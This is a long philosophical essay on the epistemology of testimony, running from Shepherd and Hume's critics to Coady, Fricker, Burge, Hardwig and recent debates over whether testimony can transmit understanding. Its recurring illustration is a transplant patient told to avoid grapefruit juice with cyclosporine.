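Mary Shepherd, a Scottish philosopher, criticized Hume's theory of causes and his treatment of miracles in *Essays on the Perception of an External Universe* (1827). According to *Shepherd's social epistemology* (Bartha 2025), she held that a hearer may treat testimony as true by default, unless he has an unanswered reason to doubt it. He needs no prior evidence that the speaker, or speakers in general, are reliable. This applies to testimony about extraordinary events as well as ordinary ones.

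Bartha reads Shepherd as claiming that something both causes us to believe testimony and justifies us in doing so. If that is right, she rejects Hume's best answer to Campbell and Reid, which depends on separating what causes belief from what justifies it. But a default in favour of believing testimony doesn't settle how probable a report is. A hearer who knows nothing else may be justified in believing a witness who reports a rare event, but lose that justification once he learns the base rate. A defender of Shepherd can count the base rate as a reason for doubt. The defender and a follower of Hume will then often believe the same reports, and will disagree mainly about hearers who have no information either way.

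Shepherd followed Reid on testimony, but she denied that common sense or universal agreement could justify a principle of metaphysics. On Bartha's reading, she thought we should never base a philosophical judgment on someone else's authority alone, because we ought to draw our own conclusions. This is close to Kant's division, since someone who missed an event cannot work out what happened just by thinking, but he can examine for himself an argument that everything must have a cause.

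### Belief and understanding

Campbell, Reid and Price were concerned with belief rather than understanding, and so was Shepherd when she wrote about events. A reader who works out that ticket 297,413 probably won has learned nothing about why it won. Reid comes closest to discussing understanding when he describes reason as an infant in arms. A child who waited for proof before believing adults would be slow to learn words, and without words she could follow few explanations. This partly supports Augustine about children, but it leaves open whether an adult beginner must trust her teacher.

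Kant, and Shepherd on philosophical principles, bear on understanding more directly, because they ask a person to see the grounds of a claim for herself. But they ask this only in some subjects, and people need understanding in the others too. For example, it is a fact of experience that an enzyme in the intestine breaks down cyclosporine, so Kant would let a patient accept this from her pharmacist. She still has to work out for herself what it means for a drug given through a vein.

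## The twentieth-century argument that trust cannot be avoided

For more than a century after Shepherd, English-speaking philosophers wrote little about testimony. C. A. J. Coady reopened the dispute with an article in 1973 and a book, *Testimony*, in 1992. Hume had said that we trust witnesses because we have observed that their reports usually match the facts, and Coady asked whose observations these were.

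### Whose observations?

Hume might mean that each hearer has observed for herself that testimony is usually reliable. Coady argues that hardly anyone has observed enough to establish this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his list of things people believe without checking. Many of us have never seen a baby born, and most of us have never examined the circulation of the blood, the geography of the world or a fair sample of our country's laws.

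Hume might instead mean that people in general have observed it. Against this reading, Coady repeats Campbell's charge of circularity, since a hearer learns what other people have observed mainly from their testimony.

Hume could reply that a hearer need only check some reports herself and can then trust the rest. Suppose a woman has checked five hundred statements about buses, shops and the weather, and nearly all of them were true. She has a good reason to believe the next statement about a bus. But Hume himself held that experience of one kind of report may be poor evidence about another, so she has a much weaker reason to believe what she reads in a textbook about blood. She can test a claim about something remote if it has a consequence she can see. If an astronomer says that an eclipse will begin at 11.14 and it does, she has tested the astronomer without knowing any astronomy. Few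 claims about history or law can be tested in this way.

Hume's defenders also question whether the circle matters. They say eyesight has no independent support either, so a hearer may use past testimony to support testimony. This is a fair reply, but it gives up an important claim of the inductive account, that testimony needs support from other sources and eyesight does not.

### Did Hume hold the view that Coady attacks?

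O'Brien, who used to read Hume in the usual way, argues in *Humeanism and the Epistemology of Testimony* that Hume did not hold the inductive account. He points out that the familiar passages come from an essay on miracles, which concerns reports we already have reason to doubt. Elsewhere Hume writes as though trust were normal. In the *Treatise* he accepts that we may believe historians about Caesar's murder, although no reader examines every copyist in between. In an essay on the study of history he says that without history we would be "for ever children in understanding", because it gives us the experience of all past ages.

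On this reading, Hume meant everyone's experience, and he thought people could rightly take most of it on trust. They use induction to decide when a report deserves a closer look, and much of the experience behind that induction also came from other people.

A letter from Hume makes this reading difficult. His friend Hugh Blair had sent him a manuscript in which Campbell accused Hume of using "experience" in two senses. Hume answered that nobody can have any experience but his own. Other people's experience becomes his only when he believes their testimony, and this belief "proceeds from his own experience of human nature." O'Brien suggests that a man's own experience could include what he has learned from books. But that would make Hume's argument circular again, as Campbell charged. O'Brien admits that the letter is a problem and offers his account as a "rational reconstruction" of things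 Hume says in different places.

If O'Brien is right, Coady's charge misses Hume, but it still applies to the inductive account that philosophers have named after him.

### A community whose reports are never true

Coady also has an argument that does not depend on how much anyone has checked. If experience alone connects testimony with the facts, we might have found that the two never match. Coady asks us to imagine a community of "Martians" whose testimony never matches the facts.

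Suppose a visitor tries to learn the Martians' language. She hears them use a certain word in front of trees and writes down "tree". But whenever one of them seems to tell another that there is a tree behind the hill, she looks and finds none. Coady asks what reason she would have to think that they were reporting anything. If they said this exactly when there was no tree, she should translate the sentence as a denial, which would make it true. If there were no pattern, the sentence would be useless to the Martians, and their children could hardly learn what it meant. Coady concludes that people cannot have a practice of reporting unless their reports are often true, so we cannot simply have discovered by experience that testimony often matches the facts.

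The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds by comparing testimony to private swimming pools. The idea of a private pool does not imply wealth, but people would stop building pools if nobody had any money. Similarly, people would stop listening to reports if these were nearly always false. Truth may be necessary for the practice to continue, but we still need experience to find out how reliable it is.

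Coady's argument also proves less than it seems to. It resembles one by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we cannot interpret people unless we assume that most of their beliefs are true. But most of anyone's beliefs are too obvious to mention, such as the belief that there is an earth. People usually tell each other things the hearer does not already know, and they are more likely to be wrong about those. The Martians could still have a language if they were right about trees and cooking but wrong about medicine. So the argument gives the transplant patient no particular reason to believe what her pharmacist says about grapefruit juice.

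### Trust in this speaker, now

Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher, doubts that anyone can use personal experience to justify trusting testimony in general, a project she calls global reduction. She defends local reduction, which requires a hearer to have grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion.

Fricker accepts that children have to believe most of what adults tell them. But adults know a great deal about people, and she says that an adult hearer is "absolutely awash with relevant circumstantial evidence" about whether to believe a speaker. The hearer should watch for signs of trouble, such as drunkenness, confusion or nervousness. This can be unconscious, as long as the hearer would notice such signs if they appeared.

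Coady gives an example in which he seems to have very little evidence for what he is told. He rings the telephone company because he has lost his bill, and an anonymous voice tells him that he owes $165, due on 15 June. He believes it without thinking about whether the speaker is honest. A defender of Fricker can reply that a belief may rest on reasons the believer does not consciously consider. Coady knows that telephone companies keep records, that the clerk gains nothing by inventing a figure, and that customers complain about wrong bills.

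These are good reasons, but they are mostly about telephone companies rather than this clerk. A numerical example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose strangers give wrong directions once in a hundred times, half of those who are wrong hesitate, and those who are right never do. Out of 1,000 strangers, 990 are right, and 5 are wrong without hesitating, so a stranger who does not hesitate has a 99.5% chance of being right. Now suppose half of strangers are wrong. Then 500 are right and 250 are wrong without hesitating, so the chance is only about 67%. In both cases, the hearer notices that the speaker does not hesitate. Her confidence should depend mainly on how often strangers are right, and she cannot learn that by watching this one.

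Fricker could answer that the hearer needs this figure only for directions, not for all testimony, and that anyone who has followed directions has a rough idea of it. That is a good answer for directions, but it does not help much with drug warnings, because a patient who obeys a warning never finds out what would have happened if she had ignored it.

O'Brien reports a different objection from the philosopher Axel Gelfert, who argues that adults keep returning to the position of children. They take up new subjects, learn languages and move to other countries, and each time they need standards they do not yet have. In O'Brien's example, a beginner learning about wine has to trust the people who tell her that Jancis is a good judge, and then trust Jancis about which flavours to look for. Only later can she doubt a restaurant that boasts about its 1991 claret. Fricker must either forbid this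 trust, which would prevent the beginner from learning, or accept that default trust continues into adulthood.

The beginner may have more choice than this suggests. She can taste the wine and treat what Jancis says as a suggestion, and she already knows something about how experts behave. But she will find it hard to test a suggestion about a flavour she cannot yet detect.

### Burge: accepting what one understands

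Reid had said that people are made to trust one another, whereas the American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to derive a right to trust from reason. In *Content Preservation* (1993) he argued that a person may accept what someone else presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it.

He argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, since random noise would hardly make sense, and that reason has the function of presenting truths. So a hearer with no contrary evidence may take the statement as coming from a source of truth. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) explains that this gives her two default entitlements: to rely on her own understanding of what the speaker said, and to rely on the speaker's rationality. She does not need evidence from experience to begin doing either, but experience can give her reason to stop.

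Burge compares being told something with remembering it. A mathematician near the end of a long proof relies on a line she established an hour ago. She does not add the premise "I remember proving this". Her memory keeps the line available. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes Burge's claim that such a process "adds no force to a justification or entitlement." He thinks conversation can play the same role between two people. If so, someone could learn a theorem from a mathematician without ever seeing the proof and still know it a priori, meaning that her justification would not depend on experience. Kant would have called her belief a prejudice. Burge later extended his argument to proofs by computer.

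An obvious difficulty is that liars are often rational. Burge answers that lying for fun is a kind of craziness, so a rational person lies only for some special reason. But people who are selling something often have such a reason. Burge's principle lets a hearer reject what a salesman says once she has grounds for doubt. Fricker calls rules of this sort "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating," complaining that they do not require the hearer to look for such grounds.

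A supporter of Burge can reply that most hearers already know about salesmen and don't have to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute may then nearly disappear. If Fricker requires only that a hearer would notice signs of dishonesty, her account demands little more than the default-trust account does. Most people could not meet her requirement if it meant making a special effort each time.

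Locke's forgetful man still believes the theorem about triangles but can no longer see why it is true. If being told something is like remembering it, a hearer can know the theorem without ever having understood why it is true.

### The child who learns by believing

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote the notes in *On Certainty* shortly before his death in 1951. In remark 160 he says that a child learns by believing the adult, and that doubt comes after belief. Augustine also put trust before judgment, but his argument relied on God's care for human beings and on a view of the soul, while Wittgenstein's relies only on what a person needs in order to doubt something. A child who wonders whether the animal in the garden is really a fox already uses the word "fox" as adults taught her to, and compares the animal with others she has no doubts about. If she had questioned every word from the beginning,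 she could not ask whether the animal is a fox.

Wittgenstein's student Elizabeth Anscombe applied this idea to Caesar's assassination. Hume had written as though our belief in it depended on a chain of reports going back to eyewitnesses. Anscombe replied that we are surer of the assassination than of anything about the chain. Historians take the assassination for granted and can use it to judge whether a record is accurate. Coliva's *Hinge trust* (2025) draws on the same notes and argues that trust comes before distrust, because we need the idea of trust to make sense of distrust.

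However, research mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that children are more selective about what they believe than Reid thought. This does not refute Wittgenstein, since a child who rejects one statement may do so because she has accepted others. But his remark cannot show that what she has accepted is true. A child can learn a false history of her country from her teachers in the same way she would learn a true one. The remark also applies less well to adults. An adult beginning chemistry already has a language and thousands of settled beliefs, so she can doubt her teacher from the first lesson.

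### Ninety-nine authors

John Hardwig argued that trust is also unavoidable for experts in their own subjects. His *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) reproduces the first page of a 1983 physics article with 99 authors. They had fired a beam of light at a tank of liquid hydrogen to produce charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they form. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig how they did it.

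Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups to study the photographs. They measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data.

Nobody could have done all this alone. Hardwig says many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. A few people wrote the first draft, but he warns that even they may not have completely understood the experiment and the analysis. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to the theory that their results might require.

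Hardwig sets out the structure of such work with letters:

- A has established *m*, and B has established *n*.
- C accepts *m* on A's word and works out *o* from it.
- D accepts *n* from B and *o* from C, and works out *p* from them.
- E accepts *p* from D.

Suppose that nobody could reach *p* in any other way, and that no one person has examined the evidence for all of *m*, *n* and *o*. Hardwig asks whether anyone knows *p*. If D and E do, then a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. If we insist that a knower must have the evidence, then the group of five knows *p* but no member does, so D could say "we know" but not "I know".

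Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, though he suspects that many will prefer to say that the group knows. He mentions that "a courageous enough epistemologist" could deny that such research produces knowledge at all. Locke would probably have denied it, since he did not count even the man who trusted a geometer as having knowledge. On that view, most of modern physics would not be knowledge, however good the evidence.

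The view that the group knows *p* has an advantage when we ask about understanding, because the group can answer new questions that no member could answer alone. If someone discovers a mistake in *m*, for example, C can work out how it affects *o*, and D can then work out how that affects *p*. But the members must know whom to ask, and none of them ends up able to explain *p* from the beginning.

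Hardwig uses a harder example to test the idea that one person can know something on another's authority. An eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig has checked the physicist's credentials but has no idea what a quark is. He may know that the physicist's sentence is true, but it is doubtful that he knows what it means, because he could not tell what would make it false. The transplant patient understands much more of what she is told, since she knows what grapefruit juice is and what her pharmacist wants her to do.

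Hardwig also claims that an expert's word gives a layman a good reason to believe something without giving him evidence that it is true. He argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when another person learns that an expert has evidence for it. That is right about the total evidence in the world, but the layman did not have the expert's evidence before. By Price's kind of calculation, the expert's word can make the claim far more probable for him, so he has gained evidence in the ordinary sense. Hardwig says most of his argument survives if we admit this, because the layman's reasons still depend on the expert's having better ones.

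In a 1991 article, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of other inquirers "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Defenders of the inductive account reply that scientists have evidence for this trust. Researchers compete, repeat important experiments and can make their names by exposing mistakes, so publishing a false result is risky. Hardwig had already noted that scientists seldom repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it looks wrong, but the threat of checking may keep people honest even when nobody checks.

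### What remains of thinking for oneself

Kant had made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error. Hardwig calls this a "romantic ideal". Hardwig says he could stop depending on any one expert by studying hard enough, but if he tried to do this with all of them, he would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient should not diagnose her own illness, even after reading about it. She can raise an objection, but her doctor has to judge whether it is good, and she may have to accept that it is mistaken even though it still seems good to her.

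Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is protecting a colleague. When the best experts disagree, the layman should suspend judgment if he can. Otherwise he may look for a better expert, but he will usually have to ask other experts who that is. To find out whether his cardiologist is any good, for example, he asks other doctors.

Fricker replied to arguments of this kind in *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006). She imagines a being that could find out everything for itself and never had to take anyone's word. Human beings have too little time and talent for that, and she agrees that a person who refused all testimony would know very little. But she thinks a hearer can defer to a speaker and still govern her own beliefs. The hearer should recognize that the speaker is sincere and better placed to know the answer, and should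 not be aware of any serious testimony to the contrary.

This is a much weaker requirement than Kant's, and people can often meet it. One of the 99 physicists may have worked beside the colleagues whose figures she accepts, and the team met before publication to argue about how to analyse the data, so she has some evidence of her own about who is careful. A reader of the article has never met any of them, so he has to judge them by the journal that published their work and by what other physicists say about it. He is therefore relying on more testimony to decide whether he may rely on theirs.

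## Whether an explanation can hand over understanding

Fricker and Hardwig disagreed about how much of her own judgment a person keeps when she relies on other people's word, but both thought she would learn very little without relying on others. From about 2008, several philosophers argued that she cannot come to understand things from their word, however many facts she learns from it.

Linda Zagzebski wrote that year that a careful believer can acquire knowledge from testimony, but that a teacher can give understanding only indirectly, by recreating the conditions that produce it and hoping the student will come to understand too. Alison Hills (2009) held that testimony can justify a belief but is not usually a good way to acquire understanding. Duncan Pritchard (2010) gave an example about a child and a house fire that both sides now discuss, though he did not argue for pessimism outright.

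Hazlett points out in *Understanding and Testimony* that pessimism compares understanding with knowledge of facts. A pessimist therefore has to find an obstacle that prevents testimony from passing on understanding but not knowledge. Many replies try to show that the supposed obstacle would prevent both.

Hazlett also distinguishes several things that people call understanding. People can understand why a building collapsed, what it is like to be pregnant, or what the word "gingerbread" means. They can also understand a thing or subject, such as New York or organic chemistry. Someone who says she understands that the flight is late means only that she knows it. The dispute is mainly about understanding why something is so and understanding a thing or subject, and Hazlett doubts that these differ much. It is hard to imagine someone who understands the Comanche dominance of the Great Plains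 but has no idea why or how it happened.

### Hills's six abilities

Hills says that a person who understands why something is so has the connection between the fact and its reason under her control. Call the fact *p* and the reason *q*. For the transplant patient, *p* is that grapefruit juice raises the level of cyclosporine in her blood, and *q* is that the juice disables an enzyme that would have broken down some of the drug. On Hills's list, which Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes, someone who understands why *p* can:

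1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probable;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case;
5. give *q* as the explanation when she learns that *p*;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case.

A patient who has heard only the pharmacist's instruction may have the first ability, since she could probably follow an explanation if he gave her one, but she has none of the others. Once he has explained the effect, she can describe it to a friend in her own words. If a blood test shows too much cyclosporine after a week of juice at breakfast, she can say why. If she had read about the enzyme before anyone warned her about the juice, she could have worked out the warning herself.

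A customer who has only memorized the explanation could also mention the enzyme when asked about juice, but he will struggle with similar cases. If a doctor prescribes an antifungal drug and says that it blocks the same enzyme, the patient, unlike the customer, will expect her cyclosporine level to rise.

She will find it harder to reason from an effect back to its cause. If she learned that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, lowers cyclosporine levels, she might guess that it makes the body produce more of the enzyme. She would be largely right, but she could not rule out other explanations, such as that the herb stops the capsules from dissolving. For that she would need to know what else can change the level of a drug. So she has most of the abilities Hills lists to some degree, and it would be odd to say that she understands nothing about the juice. Pessimists and optimists disagree about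 whether she got this understanding from the pharmacist or produced it herself from what he told her.

### The child and the house fire

Pritchard imagines a father who understands why his house burned down. His young son asks why, and he answers that the wiring was faulty, but the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard says this answer does not give the boy understanding, and pessimists add that he now knows why the house burned down without understanding why.

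Hazlett objects that this contrast mixes two methods. We rely on what sounds right when we say that the boy doesn't understand, but on a theory when we say that he knows why. The theory is that anyone who knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring thereby knows why it burned down. If we go only by what sounds right, the boy could say that he doesn't really know why the house burned down, since he cannot see how wiring starts a fire. He could also say that he understands why it burned down (the wiring) but not how the fire started.

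Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, offers a simpler diagnosis. A five-year-old has no idea what would be true if the wiring were faulty, so he has not understood the sentence. He therefore does not learn the fact either, and the example does not show that testimony can pass on knowledge without understanding.

We can restore the contrast by replacing the boy with an adult who knows what a loose connection is but thinks electricity is dangerous only because it gives people shocks. She reads in the fire report that a loose connection caused the fire, and she believes it. She now knows the cause but cannot see how it started the fire. Then somebody tells her that current heats a loose connection, and that this one got hot enough to set fire to the timber beside it. She already knows that hot things set wood alight, so she now has some understanding of why the house burned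 down. The example shows that "faulty wiring" was too short an explanation for this hearer, but it gives no reason to think a longer one would also have failed.

### Does understanding take more work?

Pritchard argues that understanding is a strong achievement, meaning a success that comes from overcoming a significant obstacle or using considerable ability. Knowledge does not have to be one. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a tourist arrives in Chicago and asks the first adult she meets how to get to the Sears Tower. She comes to know the way, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit. If learning from testimony is always this easy and gaining understanding never is, testimony cannot give understanding.

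Optimists say that understanding can be easy. In one of Hazlett's examples, someone comes home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog nibbling on a scrap of it, and she immediately understands what happened. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) collects similar cases in which someone simply states the cause. A colleague explains why he is late by saying only "Traffic." People on the platform at Paddington Station hear over the loudspeaker that a passenger's illness has delayed the train to King's Cross, and they all understand why they are waiting.

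A pessimist may reply that the passengers understand very little, since none of them knows what the illness was or how it held up the train. Grimm answers that a little understanding has still been passed on, just as a person who passes on a mild case of flu has still passed on the flu. The passengers can now rule out a strike or a breakdown, and they can build on what they have learned. One word is enough to explain the colleague's lateness because the hearer can fit it into what she already understands about roads, cars and rush hours.

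Paulina Sliwa goes further and argues that understanding is simply a matter of knowing. Greco then asks why testimony could not transmit understanding, if understanding is a kind of knowledge and testimony can transmit knowledge. Boyd warns against inferring too quickly that it can. Some philosophers think that testimony cannot transmit moral knowledge, for instance, and understanding might be similarly limited. We still have to check whether anything prevents testimony from transmitting it.

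Boyd also considers nontrivial examples, pointing out that what is hard for most people can be easy for someone with the right background. In baseball, a pitcher sometimes throws four balls wide on purpose, which lets the batter walk to first base. A regular spectator who wonders why may need to hear only that the next batter is much weaker. A newcomer would need to learn several rules and some strategy, and then put them together.

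The spectator's understanding can still be an achievement. Pritchard himself says that when the golfer Tiger Woods sinks a long putt easily, it is no less an achievement, because his skill took years to develop. Boyd says the same of an expert who understands a new result as soon as she hears it. If ease disqualified her, she could come to understand less in her subject as she learned more about it.

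These replies refute the claim that testimony can never give understanding, but teachers know that explanations often fail. Malfatti accounts for this by arguing that a person understands a fact when it fits with other things she accepts, which means that it follows from them, does not contradict them and has a place among them. Suppose a pupil believes that Louis XVI of France had absolute power and was himself the source of the law. Her teacher says that the king was executed because a court condemned him. The pupil can now derive the execution from the court's sentence, but she cannot see how a court could have judged such a king. She has to revise her idea of his power before the explanation helps her much. She might not have to revise anything to learn a single fact from a reliable teacher.

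### Can telling give someone an ability?

Another argument starts from Hills's list of abilities. If understanding consists of these, it should be as hard to pass on as other abilities, such as swimming, which hardly anyone learns from a textbook. Hills thinks testimony can pass on such abilities only in combination with practice.

But people do acquire some abilities just by being told. Hazlett gives a cook's test for how done a steak is. If the cook lightly touches her thumb with her index finger and presses the muscle below the thumb, it feels like rare meat. Adding the middle finger makes it feel like medium rare, adding the ring finger like medium, and adding the little finger like well done. A reader can use this test on the first steak she cooks. Grimm describes someone who has never mixed a cocktail but makes a decent Tom Collins by following instructions.

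Adam Carter and Ted Poston, who think that practical knowledge is hard to pass on, would say that such people only apply an ability they already had. They give the example of an expert fisherman who hears how to tie a new knot. Grimm asks what the existing ability could be in the cocktail case. If it is only the ability to follow directions, then knowing how to mix a drink and knowing how to cook a curry would be parts of one enormous ability, which seems wrong.

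This dispute makes little difference to the patient. She has reasoned all her life about things that block one route and leave another open, such as a closed road that delays the bus but not the train. When she hears about the enzyme, she can apply this skill to her capsules and the hospital drip without first practising on other drugs. A student of quantum mechanics probably does have to work through problems, because few of the skills he already has suit the subject.

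Hazlett also argues that abilities are results of understanding, not parts of it. We can explain climate change because we understand it, so even if nobody could pass on the abilities directly, someone might pass on the understanding that produces them. This answers the pessimist's argument as stated but helps little in practice, because if understanding always brings these abilities, a hearer who still lacks them after an explanation has not understood.

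### Nobody can see the connection for her

Many pessimists, including Burnyeat, think that to understand a fact, the hearer has to see for herself how it is connected to the reason for it. Grimm's example is that 7 + 5 is necessarily 12. I can believe this on your word, but your word isn't enough for me to see that it must be true.

Boyd agrees that a speaker cannot transmit the act of grasping a connection, but he denies that testimony must do this to give a hearer understanding. To learn a fact from testimony, a hearer must also interpret the sentence and form the belief herself, yet we do not conclude that testimony gives her only the materials for knowledge. In easy cases, he argues, she grasps the connection as she makes sense of the words, so testimony is a direct source of her understanding. When she has to do substantial further work, it is only an indirect source.

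The patient already knows that swallowed food passes through the intestine, so when the pharmacist tells her that the juice disables an enzyme there, she sees at once why more of the drug gets through. Testimony is a direct source of that understanding. But if she works out a month later, in hospital, that the juice should matter less when the drug is given by drip, she reaches that conclusion herself, using what the pharmacist told her.

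How we describe such cases depends on what we mean by "transmit". Grimm imagines a dinner guest who needs a corkscrew. If I hand him one, I have clearly transmitted it. If I take it apart first and give him the pieces, he will assume I am joking. Pessimists think that a speaker hands over knowledge whole but understanding in pieces.

Grimm argues that a hearer has to do some work even to gain knowledge from testimony. If someone tells you that phonemes can take variant allophones, you learn nothing unless you know what those words mean. Ordinary remarks also need interpreting. In an example Grimm borrows from the philosopher Andrew Peet, a host tells a hungry friend that there isn't any food, and she has to work out whether he means food he owns, food he is willing to share or food she would like. If transmission rules out any work by the hearer, testimony transmits neither knowledge nor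 understanding, but if some work is allowed, it can transmit both to a hearer who is ready for them.

But Grimm also says that the hearer probably does different work in each case. To gain knowledge, she has to recover what the speaker meant, and to gain understanding, she has to piece things together. A pessimist can point out that the friend knows there is no food once she has worked out what the host meant and believed him. But Burnyeat's pupil, who could recite a proof perfectly, might know what every line meant and still not see why the theorem was true. This is a real difference between knowing and understanding, though it appears only when the material is hard for the hearer.

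### Trust, and who answers for the explanation

Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, considers the arguments from effort and from grasping, along with a third argument that a hearer who gains knowledge from testimony relies on a kind of trust that is incompatible with understanding. Presumably this is because she leaves the grounds to the speaker, whereas someone who understands sees the grounds herself. Malfatti thinks we can resist all three arguments. Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, replied that one of them has a stronger version that avoids her objection. He thinks this version fails too, and that if understanding cannot be transmitted, the nature of trust is not the reason. He also argues that understanding can be transmitted, though he says a puzzle about this remains.

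People learn from one another by hearing stories, looking at what someone shows them and asking questions about an explanation, as well as by believing what someone asserts, which is the case pessimists tend to picture. To test whether an exchange counts as testimony, Hazlett suggests looking for three signs that the hearer is relying on testimony. She would give up what she learned if she found that the speaker was not credible. She may refer anyone who asks for evidence to the speaker, and she may blame the speaker if what she learned turns out to be wrong.

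All three signs are present in the patient's belief about the enzyme. If the pharmacist turned out to be an impostor, she would stop believing that the enzyme exists. If a friend asks how anyone knows it exists, she can only say that the pharmacist told her. But if the friend asks why the enzyme should matter less when the drug goes straight into a vein, she can answer that herself, and if her reasoning is bad she cannot blame the pharmacist. So she trusts him for the facts in his explanation but is responsible for the inference herself. Hazlett's signs show that understanding can depend on testimony, but not that every part of it does.

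### Three positions a hearer can be in

Much of this dispute becomes clearer if we separate what a hearer trusts from what she sees for herself.

| What the hearer has | What she takes on trust | What she can do with a new question |
|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict, such as "no grapefruit juice" | The verdict itself | Guess, or ask again |
| An explanation whose premises she has not checked | The premises | Work out an answer, which may be wrong if a premise is |
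| An explanation that she has checked throughout | Nothing | Work out an answer, and find the premise at fault if it fails |

Pessimists are clearly right about bare verdicts, however many correct ones a patient collects.

Hardly anyone has checked every part of an explanation, except in subjects such as elementary geometry. A pharmacologist who has measured cyclosporine levels herself still trusts the people who calibrated her instruments, and none of Hardwig's 99 physicists had checked the whole of their own experiment. If understanding required checking every part, almost no scientist would understand her own subject. A pessimist who says that scientists understand things must therefore accept that people can understand an explanation while taking some of its premises on trust.

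Locke's man who took the geometer's word shows how this can work. He takes the result about triangles on trust, but he understands how the result about four-sided figures follows from it.

### When the premises are false

Malfatti describes a woman who notices that some planets occasionally seem to move backwards across the sky. Someone tells her that these planets move on small circles, called epicycles, while they travel round the earth on larger ones. She knows almost no astronomy and has no reason to doubt him. The explanation makes sense to her, and the backward motion no longer surprises her. But the planets do not circle the earth, and most of us would deny that she understands why they seem to move backwards.

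Some philosophers conclude that an explanation must be true to give understanding. Catherine Elgin disagrees, because scientists rely on models they know to be false. The ideal gas model treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract one another. No such gas exists, yet the model helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature relate in real gases. Elgin also mentions a child who thinks humans descended from apes. Biologists would correct him, since humans and present-day apes share a common ancestor, but he understands more than a classmate who thinks humans descended from butterflies.

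Malfatti therefore tries to do without a truth requirement. She says a person should test her beliefs against experience and compare them with what other people think, especially experts. The woman with the epicycles fails because nearly everyone who has studied the planets now rejects her explanation. This is good advice for a hearer, but it does not explain what understanding is. A student in Alexandria in the year 200 would have found that the best astronomers agreed about epicycles and that their predictions mostly worked. He was reasonable to believe them, but he was as wrong about the planets as she is. Malfatti leaves open whether her two tests are enough.

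A better question is what the false premise gets wrong. The gas model ignores the size of the molecules, but this hardly affects how the gas behaves at ordinary pressures, so someone using the model will usually predict correctly what happens when she squeezes or heats the gas. The epicycle story is wrong about what explains Mars's apparent backward motion. Mars seems to turn back because the earth overtakes it, but someone who believes in epicycles would expect this to happen even if the earth stood still.

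The patient's explanation could contain either kind of error. When the pharmacist says that the juice "blocks" the enzyme instead of "destroys" it, the patient may misjudge how long the effect lasts, but she is still right about its cause. If he had told her instead that the juice makes the stomach wall let more of the drug through, she would still correctly conclude that the juice matters less when the drug is given by drip. But when her doctor mentioned that an antifungal drug blocks an enzyme, she would see no connection with her cyclosporine. She would understand the pharmacist's story but not why the juice is dangerous, even though the story sometimes led her to the right answer.

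A premise can also be true by luck. Suppose a man pretending to be a pharmacist tries to impress a woman by inventing an enzyme to explain why a certain juice is dangerous. By coincidence, the enzyme exists and does exactly what he says. Most philosophers would deny that she knows about the enzyme, but according to Boyd, they disagree about whether she could still understand. Jonathan Kvanvig and Kevin Morris hold that understanding can survive this kind of luck, while Grimm and Pritchard have held that it cannot. Grimm and Pritchard do accept that understanding can survive a milder kind of luck, such as when she happens to ask the only real pharmacist in a street full of impostors. On Kvanvig's and Morris's view, she could understand why the juice is dangerous without knowing why, which would be a problem for anyone who thinks, like Sliwa, that understanding is simply knowledge.

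### A teacher who does not believe her own lesson

If a hearer can understand an explanation whose premises she takes on trust, does the speaker have to understand it too? In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019), Malfatti imagines a science teacher, Lilith, who privately denies that humans are warming the planet. The head of her school asks her to teach the subject, so she reads the scientific reports carefully and explains them well. She can answer her pupils' questions, draw the right conclusions from the theory and say what would happen if emissions fell. The pupils trust her and believe what she says.

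Malfatti says that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she rejects the theory that explains it. Her pupils come to understand both. Malfatti uses a second story to answer the objection that the pupils get their understanding from the scientists and Lilith only passes it along. Lilith's sister reports that rats are multiplying in southern India, and Lilith works out that, according to the theory, rising heat and a shortage of water could have killed off the cats that ate them. In the story this is correct and no scientist has thought of it, so her pupils are the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

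Lilith had to understand the theory to work out the part about the cats. Pupils who follow her explanation need its premises to be true and need to see how the conclusion follows, but they do not need her to believe it.

### Moral testimony

Moral understanding is the hardest case for optimists, and Hazlett sets it aside because it raises further questions. Hills imagines a woman, Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. Eleanor realizes that it raises a moral question, but instead of thinking about it she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is trustworthy and has good judgment, so Eleanor believes her. Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, so if the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong.

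Hills thinks something is still missing. If Eleanor gives up meat, she does the right thing because her friend said so, not for the reasons that make it right. Hills holds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for those reasons. Eleanor also could not justify her decision to anyone else. And she could not tell whether it is wrong to eat fish, or whether eating meat would still be wrong without factory farming.

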